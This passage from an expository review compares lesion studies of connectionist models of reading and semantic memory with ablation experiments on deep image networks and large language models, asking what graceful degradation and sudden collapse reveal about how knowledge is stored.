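Plaut and Shallice found the same mixture of errors in networks with other layouts, with a different learning procedure, and with extra layers that produced speech sounds. The mixture largely disappeared when the damage was after the attractors or in the connections that formed them. The networks that best resisted damage also tended to produce the most wrong words. Strong attractors can repair a damaged pattern, but they can also turn it into a complete but wrong answer, as happened in the Boltzmann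 machine.

The damaged network kept much knowledge that a test scoring only exact words would have missed. After Hinton and Shallice cut every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network got 40% of words right and omitted the rest. But in 92% of these omissions, its pattern was closer to the right category than to any of the other four.

Selective deficits can be misleading. When Hinton and Shallice damaged the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words but no more than 34% of any other category. In a patient, this might have suggested a separate store for foods, but the effect vanished when they trained the same network from different random starting connection strengths.

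### Concrete and abstract words

Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones. Patient PW, for example, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. Patient CAV showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Together, their results form a double dissociation with a crossover, and one proposed explanation was that the brain stores the meanings of concrete and abstract words in different places.

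Plaut and Shallice trained another network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact". They gave the concrete words more features of meaning because earlier theories held that such words have richer meanings. Then they cut either connections on the direct pathway from letters to meaning or connections leading to the clean-up units. The table shows the percentage of words read correctly, averaged over 50 lesions of each kind.

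| Connections cut | Letters to middle units: concrete | Letters to middle units: abstract | Meaning to clean-up units: concrete | Meaning to clean-up units: abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 51 | 91 | 87 |
| 20% | 53 | 25 | 79 | 79 |
| 30% | 38 | 16 | 66 | 69 |
| 50% | 17 | 4 | 44 | 56 |
| 70% | 7 | 2 | 28 | 43 |

All four columns decline gradually, but together they contain a crossover. A network that has lost 20% of its connections from the letters reads more concrete words than one that has lost 70% of its connections to the clean-up units (53% versus 28%), but fewer abstract words (25% versus 43%).

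Concrete and abstract words both use all of this network, but its two pathways do different jobs, and the two kinds of word depend on them to different degrees. Concrete words have more features, so they activate the clean-up units more strongly and get more help from them, which protects these words when the direct pathway is damaged. Abstract words depend more on the direct pathway, and many of them survive when the clean-up system is largely gone.

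Plaut and Shallice checked this account by examining the intact network. As expected, concrete words drove the clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle of their range. But the account also implies that if abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, their patterns should be better organised by meaning before clean-up begins, and the network showed better organisation for concrete words instead.

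The match with patients is also imperfect. CAV, the only known patient to read abstract words better than concrete ones, made almost no semantic errors, which the model doesn't predict. Three other patients made semantic errors but no purely visual ones. Plaut and Shallice suggested that these patients might be extreme cases, because lesions of the same size in the same place have different effects depending on which connections they destroy. This is reasonable, since a patient has one lesion and the model's figures are averages over many, but it makes the model harder to refute.

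### Losing the living things

Some patients lose most of their knowledge of living things but keep much of their knowledge of objects. Patient JBR could define 79% of the words for nonliving things and 8% of the words for living ones. JBR could explain what a compass was for but answered "don't know" when asked to define a parrot. Other patients show a milder version of the reverse. Patient VER could match a spoken word to the right picture for 86% of animals and 63% of objects.

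The neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues suggested that the brain separates kinds of information rather than keeping a separate store for each category. People know a leopard mainly by how it looks and a desk mainly by what it is for, so a loss of visual knowledge would affect knowledge of animals most.

Farah and McClelland (1991) built a network on this idea in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*. To find out how much appearance and function each matter, they asked students to underline descriptions of one or the other in dictionary definitions. Descriptions of appearance outnumbered those of function by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but by only 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things.

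The network had 60 units for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge, all connected to one another and to units for names and pictures. It learned ten living and ten nonliving things as random patterns. A living thing used about 16 visual and 2 functional units on average, and a nonliving thing about 9 visual and 7 functional ones. Farah and McClelland then destroyed randomly chosen units, either visual or functional, and tested whether the network could still link names with pictures. The table shows the percentage correct, where guessing would give 5%.

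| Units destroyed in the store | Visual store: living | Visual store: nonliving | Functional store: living | Functional store: nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

Damage to each store causes a graded loss, but mainly in one category, which an average over categories can hide. As damage to the functional store increases, the network makes errors only on nonliving things, yet its overall accuracy falls gradually from 100% to about 87%, as in a textbook case of graceful degradation.

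The size of the dissociation also depends on the measure. With 99% of the visual units removed, the network's accuracy was 73% for nonliving things and 5% for living things. But when Farah and McClelland measured how closely the whole pattern of meaning matched the original, on a scale where the intact network scored 1, the damaged network scored 0.42 for nonliving things and 0.32 for living things.

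Patients who lose visual knowledge of living things often lose functional knowledge of them too, which had been a problem for Warrington's idea. One such patient could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions that didn't mention appearance, such as that of a farm animal that bellows and supplies milk. Farah and McClelland's network showed the same impairment. After they destroyed 99% of its visual units, the match between the functional pattern and the original fell to 0.65 for living things and 0.81 for nonliving things, even though every functional unit was intact.

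This happens because each unit needs signals from the rest of the pattern to reach its proper level of activity. A living thing's pattern has few functional units, and they lose most of these signals when the visual units are gone. Farah and McClelland described this as a need for a "critical mass", but the decline was steady rather than sudden. The functional match for living things was 0.92 at 20% damage and 0.80 at 60%.

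Farah and McClelland also modelled a patient who had trouble with living things only when he heard their names. He could describe a dolphin from a picture, but when he heard the word, he called it "a fish or a bird". They imitated this by cutting connections from the name units to the visual units. With 80% of these connections cut, the network identified 30% of living things and 66% of nonliving things from their names. With all of them cut, it identified no living things but 80% of nonliving ones.

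More damage had apparently improved performance on nonliving things. Farah and McClelland thought the last fifth of the connections had been sending mostly noise, which prevented the functional units from restoring the visual pattern. The improvement was only about twice the standard error of either figure, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, it contradicts the rule behind the crossover test, because the two networks differ only in the amount of damage, yet each does better than the other on one category.

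### Does damage stay where it is?

When neuropsychologists infer the mind's components from a deficit, they usually assume that the undamaged components work as before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably wrong in general. Someone who made this assumption about the damaged network would wrongly conclude, from its loss of functional knowledge of living things, that the lesion had reached the functional store.

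Farah made the same case for two other deficits, one in moving visual attention away from a place and one in consciously recognising faces. She argued that in all three cases, dropping the assumption led to a more plausible picture of the normal mind. She proposed that researchers instead treat the brain's processing as graded, distributed and interactive.

In response to Farah, the commentary *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argued that researchers could reject locality without accepting distributed representation, and many already did. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997) objected in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* that her treatment was not rigorous enough for anyone to evaluate her claims.

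The commentary is right about representation. Suppose one unit stands for a parrot's appearance and another for the fact that it is kept as a pet, and the second switches on only with help from the first. Destroying the first unit will then keep the second from switching on, even though the code is local. Damage to one part affects others because the parts depend on one another, whether or not the representation is distributed across them.

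### Double dissociations that vanish with size

The concrete-word network had only ten middle units and ten clean-up units between letters and meaning. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that networks can produce double dissociations simply because they are small. They trained networks on many regular items that followed one rule and a few irregular ones, then damaged the networks in several ways. In small networks, either kind of item could fail first, which looked like a double dissociation. As they added hidden units, the cases in which regular items failed first disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which irregular items were always more vulnerable.

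In a small network, losing one hidden unit can reverse an output. Suppose an output unit receives +5 from one hidden unit and −4 from another, for a total of +1. Losing the first changes the total to −4. Bullinaria measured each contribution as a fraction of the total in networks with ten inputs and ten outputs. With 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, and with 100, very few were. Bullinaria estimated that avoiding such reversals takes tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

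This explains the localised deficits in Wood's early simulations. It also means that a few units can act as modules in a network whose code is nominally distributed.

The single dissociation that remains in large networks, in which damage impairs irregular items more than regular ones, results from training. Training on one regular item changes the connections in a way that also helps the other regular items, while the changes for irregular items partly cancel out. The summed inputs to the output units therefore end up further from the threshold between a right and a wrong answer for regular items. Cutting connections pulls all these sums towards zero, and the items nearest the threshold fail first. These are usually the items the network learned last.

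Bullinaria does not dispute the result for concrete and abstract words. In that network, the two lesions damaged pathways with different functions, and the remaining disagreement is over whether to call those pathways modules.

Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 conclusion in a network with 100 hidden units that learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items. Training on an item more often protects it from damage, as regularity does, and the two effects roughly balanced when the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones. Light damage then affected mostly regular items, while heavy damage affected mostly irregular ones. Bullinaria could even produce a crossover by comparing networks that had lost hidden units with networks that had lost connections.

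This exception requires a careful balance of frequency and regularity, and two types of damage that affect them at different rates. The balance is not absurd for language, because irregular words tend to become regular or die out unless they are common. A crossover in a large network is therefore good evidence that two lesions did different things, but much weaker evidence that each lesion destroyed the store for one ability.

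### The same damage on one side or both

Schapiro and colleagues based their comparison of one-sided and two-sided damage on two groups of patients. In semantic dementia, the front parts of both temporal lobes (the anterior temporal lobes) gradually waste away, and patients lose much of their knowledge of words and things. Surgeons sometimes remove one of these lobes entirely to treat epilepsy. The great majority of patients who have this surgery score in the normal range on standard tests of such knowledge, although they take two to three times as long to answer.

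Schapiro and colleagues imitated this with a network that learned the names, descriptions and appearance of 48 objects. Its 64 hidden units formed a left hub and a right hub, with dense connections inside each hub and sparse ones between them. A two-sided lesion cut a fraction of the connections in each hub, and a one-sided lesion cut twice that fraction in a single hub. Accuracy fell much faster with two-sided damage. Even destroying one hub completely had a fairly small effect, especially if the network had some retraining afterwards.

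They worked out the reason in a simpler version without feedback. In an intact network, an object's name and its picture produce similar patterns of input to the hubs, and the network relies on this agreement to match them. Schapiro and colleagues measured agreement by the cosine between the two patterns, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a hub keeps a fraction $R$ of its incoming connections, damage does two things to it. The agreement within the hub falls to $R$ times its original value, and the hub's signals become weaker, so its weight in the combined pattern also falls in proportion to $R$. If both hubs start with perfect agreement and equal weight, the overall agreement is

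$$\frac{R_L\cdot R_L+R_R\cdot R_R}{R_L+R_R}$$

where $R_L$ and $R_R$ are the fractions that survive on the left and right. Two-sided damage leaves the hubs equally distorted and equally influential, so the formula reduces to $R$. One-sided damage leaves an intact hub whose influence grows as the other's shrinks.

| Total connections cut | Agreement, damage on both sides | Agreement, damage on one side |
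|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When only one hub is damaged, performance falls at first and then recovers as the damage increases. A half-destroyed hub still sends distorted signals strong enough to interfere with the intact one, while a completely destroyed hub sends none. Farah and McClelland had offered a similar explanation for why their network did better with all its name connections cut than with a fifth of them left.

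These figures describe agreement between patterns, not accuracy, which also depends on how similar the other objects are. But Schapiro and colleagues' simulations followed the formula closely. In the network with feedback, distorted signals circulate and increase the distortion, but the sparse connections between the hubs keep most of it on the damaged side. One-sided damage is also less harmful only when both sides share the work. If one side does nearly all of it, losing that side is worse than losing half of each.

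The advantage came from weakening and isolating the distorted signals, not from each hub holding a spare copy of the other's information. Schapiro and colleagues tested for such redundancy by leaving the network undamaged and ignoring some hidden units when they measured the patterns. The results did not differ reliably whether they ignored units on one side or the same total number across both, so the hubs were no more redundant with each other than they were internally.

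A curve that plots only total damage doesn't show how the damage is divided between hubs. At 50% damage, the same network can have an agreement of 0.5 or 1, but Lashley's measure, the percentage of cortex missing, would be the same for both lesions. Averaging over random lesions doesn't help, because random lesions are nearly always balanced. If two hubs have 500 units each and an experimenter removes half of the 1,000 at random, each hub will lose about 250, with a standard deviation of only 8. No realistic number of repetitions would include the lesion that destroys one hub and spares the other.

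## Gradual loss when deep networks are ablated

The networks that imitated patients had a few hundred units at most, and their designers chose the pathways in advance. Deep networks have many layers between input and output and can have billions of connections. Nobody decides where such a network stores a piece of knowledge, so researchers who ablate one start with almost as little idea of where to look as Lashley had.

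### Deleting layers from image networks

The clearest precedent for today's reading of smooth ablation curves comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, experimented on residual networks, which have the same kind of running total as a transformer's residual stream. Module $i$ reads the total so far and adds something to it:

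$$y_i=y_{i-1}+f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Deleting a module from a residual network leaves $y_i=y_{i-1}$, so the next module still receives a running total, with one contribution missing. In older designs such as VGG, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer gives the next one a kind of input it never received in training.

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 modules (110 layers) and, for comparison, a 15-layer VGG network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They did not train either network to tolerate missing layers. Deleting any single layer from VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single module from the residual network usually had no noticeable effect, and accuracy fell modestly only when the module was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution.

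Next they deleted several modules at random. The error rose smoothly, from about 6% in the intact network to around 20% with ten modules gone, and deleting twenty severely impaired performance. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of modules also raised the error smoothly.

An ensemble, which averages the answers of separate networks, also loses accuracy smoothly as networks are removed. Veit and colleagues therefore concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble. This inference has the same weakness as the connectionists' argument, because other systems also decline smoothly.

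### Counting the paths

They also offered an explanation. Written out in full, the output of two modules is

$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)$$

A signal can pass through each module or skip it, so $n$ modules provide $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting any module removes half of the paths. After ten deletions, $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$ paths remain, or about one in a thousand. The paper's figure of one in a million appears to be a slip. VGG has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks that path.

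Short paths survive best. If $d$ of $n$ modules are gone, the fraction of paths of length $x$ that remain is $\binom{n-d}{x}\big/\binom{n}{x}$. For the 54-module network this gives:

| Modules on the path | Paths left after 10 deletions | Paths left after 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 0.04% | 0.0000003% |

Most paths pass through about 27 modules, but Veit and colleagues found that nearly all of the training signal travelled back through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To check that these paths were enough, they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at a time. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network.

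The number of paths is a poor guide to the number of voters, however. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear, its output does not split into a separate part for each path. The paths through a module also share its weights. Single deletions had almost no effect, but if the paths were equal and independent voters, one deletion would remove half of them and, by the formula for a majority vote between two answers, raise an error of 6% to about 14%.

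Treating the 54 modules as the voters fits the single-deletion results better, but by the same formula ten deletions would raise the error to only about 8%, well below the observed 20%. These figures are rough because the real task had ten classes, but they suggest that the modules depend on one another more than the members of a committee would.

### One estimate, refined many times

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, objected that viewing a network as an ensemble of subnetworks doesn't explain how a layer can keep working when deleting other layers changes its inputs. They proposed that the first module in a stage (a run of modules that work at the same image resolution) makes a rough estimate of certain features, and the later modules refine it. Deleting a module then gives the next one a slightly worse estimate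 of the same features.

A single algorithm can degrade gracefully without being made up of many rules working together. Newton's method for square roots is an example. To find the square root of 2, start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replace the guess $x$ with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Four steps give the answer correct to eleven decimal places. Because the steps are all the same, deleting any one of them leaves the answer correct to five places, and deleting any two leaves it correct to two.

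The refinement account also fits two details of the deletion experiments. Deleting modules that change the resolution does more harm than deleting others, which makes sense if those modules also change the kind of feature the network estimates. The account would also explain why swapping modules did limited damage, since Veit and colleagues could swap only modules of matching size, which would have been refining the same sort of estimate.

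Greff and colleagues tested a further prediction. If a module's output $a$ already estimates a feature's final value $A$, the average of $a-A$ over many images should be zero. In a 50-layer residual network shown 5,000 images, the average was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the errors varied less with each successive module. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low. The evidence is weak if a stage's last output is used in place of the unknown final value, because even a random walk gets closer to the point where it stops.

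They also cited work in which all the modules in a stage shared the same weights with little loss of performance. That result is hard to reconcile with each module holding its own rules. But it does not show what networks do when their modules are free to differ, and the smooth error curve is compatible with both accounts.

### Networks that memorise

The shape of the curve also depends on what a network has learned. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained image networks on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them. They silenced more and more units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels.

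Their explanation was that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something in use. A memorising network's steeper curve is therefore not evidence of local storage, since a heavily loaded linear memory is also fragile, even though it stores information across all its connections.

The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 identically designed networks on the same images, varying the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best to new images withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on new images. Differences in how gracefully two networks degrade may therefore reflect how well they have learned the task.

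Units that responded mainly to one class of image, as they would in a local code, were no more important than the others. In the networks trained on ten classes of small photographs, removing more selective units tended to do less harm (the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.43). Morcos and colleagues set units to zero throughout, because substituting their average activity did more damage. For the hypothetical neuron with nearly constant activity described earlier, setting it to zero does more damage, so neither method is always less harmful.

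### Training with missing units

Some networks tolerate missing units because they were trained with units missing, as Séquin and Clay's were in 1990. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, which randomly omits half of a network's feature detectors on each training example. Dropout was meant to keep detectors from becoming useful only alongside several specific others.

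A single output unit shows how this works. Let it add up inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$, omit each input with probability $p$, and scale up the survivors by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average total unchanged. The average squared error is then

$$\text{error with no inputs omitted}+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2$$

The second term penalises reliance on any one input. When $p$ is one half, a signal of size 1 carried by a single input with a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1. If a hundred inputs carry the same signal with a weight of 0.01 each, the penalty is only 0.01. Training therefore favours many copies with small weights, so performance will decline smoothly in a later ablation experiment.

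Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network would make just enough copies of its stored information to survive the dropout used in training. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30%. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training, and soon afterwards their accuracy began to fall steeply. Their tolerance of ablation up to that point therefore reflected the training procedure. Networks trained on true labels withstood ablation about equally well at all three dropout rates.

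Deep networks can also tolerate damage without being trained with dropout of whole modules. Veit and colleagues did not use it in their main experiments, and when they tried it, the network became only slightly more resilient.

### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, carried out early ablations of transformers. The encoder of their English-to-French translation model had 96 attention heads. Removing a single head changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations improved.

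They then removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, and BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Performance dropped sharply beyond those points. A head that is harmless to remove alone may be one of several that can do the same job, so the researchers could not have predicted from the single-head results where the drop would come.

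The effect also depended on the layer. Most layers worked almost as well with only their best head. But in the last layer that connects the French output to the English input, keeping only one head lowered the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from the intact model's 36.

Michel and colleagues also repeated the experiment at different points in the training of a smaller translation model. After the first one or two passes through the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed. From the tenth pass, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its score. The heads started out about equally important, and training made some of them dispensable. Performance therefore declined more gradually because the model's computation had become concentrated in fewer heads, the reverse of what the argument from graceful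 degradation would suggest.

Recent experiments show how much the choice of heads can matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares random heads among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B with the five that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Five heads removed | Change on GSM8K (%) | Change on arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, set to zero | −6.0 | +0.9 |
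| Selected, set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 |
| Selected, set to their mean | −36.3 | −55.4 |

Removing the selected heads lowered general performance by only about 1%. A random set of five heads would include any of them only about once in forty tries, so a few random ablations would probably miss them all. Even if a task needed all five, its average score under random damage would fall smoothly, like that of a five-step chain.

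*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three orders for removing attention heads. Accuracy falls fastest when the heads that appear to combine information are removed first. It falls more slowly when the order is random or starts with heads that appear to preserve information. The decline can be sharper in a smaller model, which has fewer spare heads.

Studies also differ in what the horizontal axis measures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates up to 20% of heads in models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, with random sets of heads as controls. Some of these models are looped, meaning they run the same layers several times, and the experiment ablates a head on one pass at a time. The percentage for these models therefore counts each head once per pass, so removing 20% is not the same as removing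 20% of the distinct heads.

### Removing layers from language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-layer deletions on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely worsened the model's next-token predictions. The paper treats this as support for Greff and colleagues' proposal that neighbouring layers hold similar representations.

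Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia language models. Disturbing the first layer was again catastrophic, but most interventions preserved 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Lad and colleagues took this as a sign of ensembles, citing the work on residual image networks. Very similar experiments had therefore led to both earlier interpretations.

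GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suggested that dropout during training was part of the reason. But GPT-2 also has fewer parameters in each layer, so deleting a layer removes less of the model, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time as it processed ten mathematics problems, and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. These changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, and much less when it was in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half.

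They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines its prediction of the next token. This is modern evidence for the refinement account, but it doesn't rule out the committee account, since layers that barely affect one another and each adjust the same prediction also resemble a committee. The committee account fits the first half less well, because layers there build on one another's outputs.

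Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each number of layers to be cut, they removed the consecutive block of that length whose output was most similar to its input, then usually "healed" the model with a little further training. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

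Accuracy stayed nearly level as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after 45 to 55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family. But the healed models' average prediction error, measured by the probability they gave to the correct next token, rose slowly and steadily through these points. The effect of removing the same layers can therefore look gradual or abrupt, depending on the measure.

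Prediction error rose smoothly only with healing. Without it, the error also jumped at roughly the point where exam accuracy collapsed. The smooth curves therefore show the effect of damage followed by recovery, like Lashley's measurements of relearning. Gromov and colleagues also chose a favourable form of damage by removing the blocks that changed the running total least. When they instead removed the deepest layers other than the last, performance declined rapidly without healing, but after healing it nearly matched that of the more careful method.

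### When an answer takes thousands of tokens

Removing the same layers can impair reasoning immediately while leaving exam knowledge intact. In Llama-2-70B, Gromov and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as soon as they removed any layers. MMLU scores stayed flat at first even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so writing more tokens was not enough by itself to cause an immediate drop.

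Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested much longer reasoning. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined only gradually. But its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can take thousands of tokens to solve, collapsed after they removed one layer and was near zero once they had removed 10%.

A separate test varied how many tokens the models could use for thinking. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still benefited from more thinking. With two or three missing, its performance dropped sharply and more thinking hardly helped. Losing just one layer badly impaired s1.1-7B, a smaller reasoning model. In one failure, it found the correct first step of a problem, then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility. Further training on 10,000 worked examples helped somewhat but did not restore the lost ability.

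In long reasoning, one failed step can ruin the result. If a solution needs 1,000 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.9999, all of them succeed 90% of the time. If that probability drops to 0.999, all of them succeed only 37% of the time, though the drop would hardly affect scores on a test with one-step answers. Real models can detect and correct mistakes, but Wang and colleagues found that damage also impaired this ability.

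The measured effect of deleting a layer can depend on how the model gives its answer, even on the same exam. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, but deleting middle and late layers also did substantial harm when the model had to write out an answer. On GSM8K, deleting any one of several layers reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about half or more.

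### Zeroing weights in seven places

Deleting whole layers can't show which part of a layer matters. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, made smaller lesions in five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. Each lesion affected one of seven weight matrices in one layer. Four of these matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each position gets, the value matrix selects the information to pass on, and the output matrix writes it to the residual stream. The other three belong to the feed-forward layer, where the gate and up matrices set the neurons' activations and the down matrix writes the result.

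Roll and colleagues set each weight in the chosen matrix to zero with a probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They then gave the damaged model 20 language tasks, such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 responses for 21 symptoms adapted from tests for aphasia, including unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition.

When 100% of a matrix's weights are zeroed, the seven lesions in each layer have only three distinct effects, provided the layer has no bias terms. Zeroing the value or output matrix removes attention's contribution. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes attention weigh all available positions equally. Zeroing any of the three feed-forward matrices removes the feed-forward contribution.

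At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The kinds of symptom differed somewhat more. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while Roll and colleagues associated attention damage with problems of fluency and word form. But false starts, a fluency problem, were more common after feed-forward damage. Averaged over all severities, the symptom profiles of the two kinds of damage differed about as much as the profiles of lesions one step apart in severity. The difference was about twice as large when lesions zeroed every weight in the matrix. But a single lesion's profile was generally a poor guide to which part it had damaged.

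Depth had a clearer effect. Grammar problems peaked after damage to the earliest layers, most problems with meaning peaked after damage in the first half of the model, and fluency and word-form problems peaked after damage about 60% of the way through. Each peak is relative to that symptom's own range, and some symptoms were very rare. Word-form problems, for example, averaged only 0.2% of responses.

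Roll and colleagues found that lesions beyond about 70% of the depth caused almost no symptoms. This seems to conflict with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that late layers matter for the current prediction, but that study skipped whole layers and measured changes in probability, whereas Roll and colleagues damaged one matrix and examined the text. Their models always wrote the most probable token, so a late lesion could change the probabilities without changing the text.

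The intact models already had many of the same faults. In tasks that asked for connected text, the average rate of repetitive, formulaic and off-topic symptoms was 32.3% before damage and 33.4% after, and the rate of problems with meaning was 4.4% before and 4.3% after. Averaged over all lesions, the damage barely changed these rates, although individual lesions could make a model write "the" repeatedly.

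In a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing a component in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices caused repetition loops in 41% of responses, compared with 2% when they did the same to the key matrices.

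## Sudden collapse and compensation in language models

Roll and colleagues could zero a whole component in one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters without causing a detectable symptom. In another model of about that size, zeroing a single weight stops it from writing sensible text.

### One weight in seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this weight in the feed-forward down matrix of an early layer of Llama-7B. They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

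| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| The "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The comparison group was not random. It included weights larger than the super weight, so size alone can't explain the collapse.

The super weight multiplies an input that is already large and so adds a huge value to the stream that later layers receive. This value has the same size and position whatever the prompt, like the neuron with nearly constant activation described earlier. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the value, the model regained a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. A good part of the collapse therefore comes from giving later layers unfamiliar input, and that part doesn't show that the weight stored knowledge.

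Most of the models they examined had no more than three such weights, and none had more than six. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in two OLMo models, but found that zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B did no harm. Those two models could still have critical parts that are not unusually large.

### Three neurons, or forty-five

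Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to an input text and ranked neurons by how much their activation changed. Then they zeroed neurons one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. They used "neuron" broadly, for a single output of a weight matrix, and most of the critical ones were outputs of down matrices.

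The number of neurons that had to be zeroed to cause collapse ranged from 3 to 45. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to zero. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three raised it from 10 to about $6\times10^{21}$. Guessing evenly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only about 256,000, so the damaged model had concentrated its probability on wrong tokens. Qwen2.5-32B was much more robust, and zeroing 45 neurons raised its perplexity only from 7 to 101. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had survived the loss of its largest weights, went from 12 to 401 after losing eleven neurons.

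Qin and colleagues measured perplexity in two models with four critical neurons each, after zeroing every possible combination of those neurons. Performance often fell in a single step.

| Critical neurons zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

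Qin and colleagues suggested that the remaining neurons partly compensate for the missing ones. This fits the figures better than their other suggestion, that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others. Losing one part of such a circuit should disable it, but any one of the four neurons was nearly enough to keep the model working, which looks more like four spare copies.

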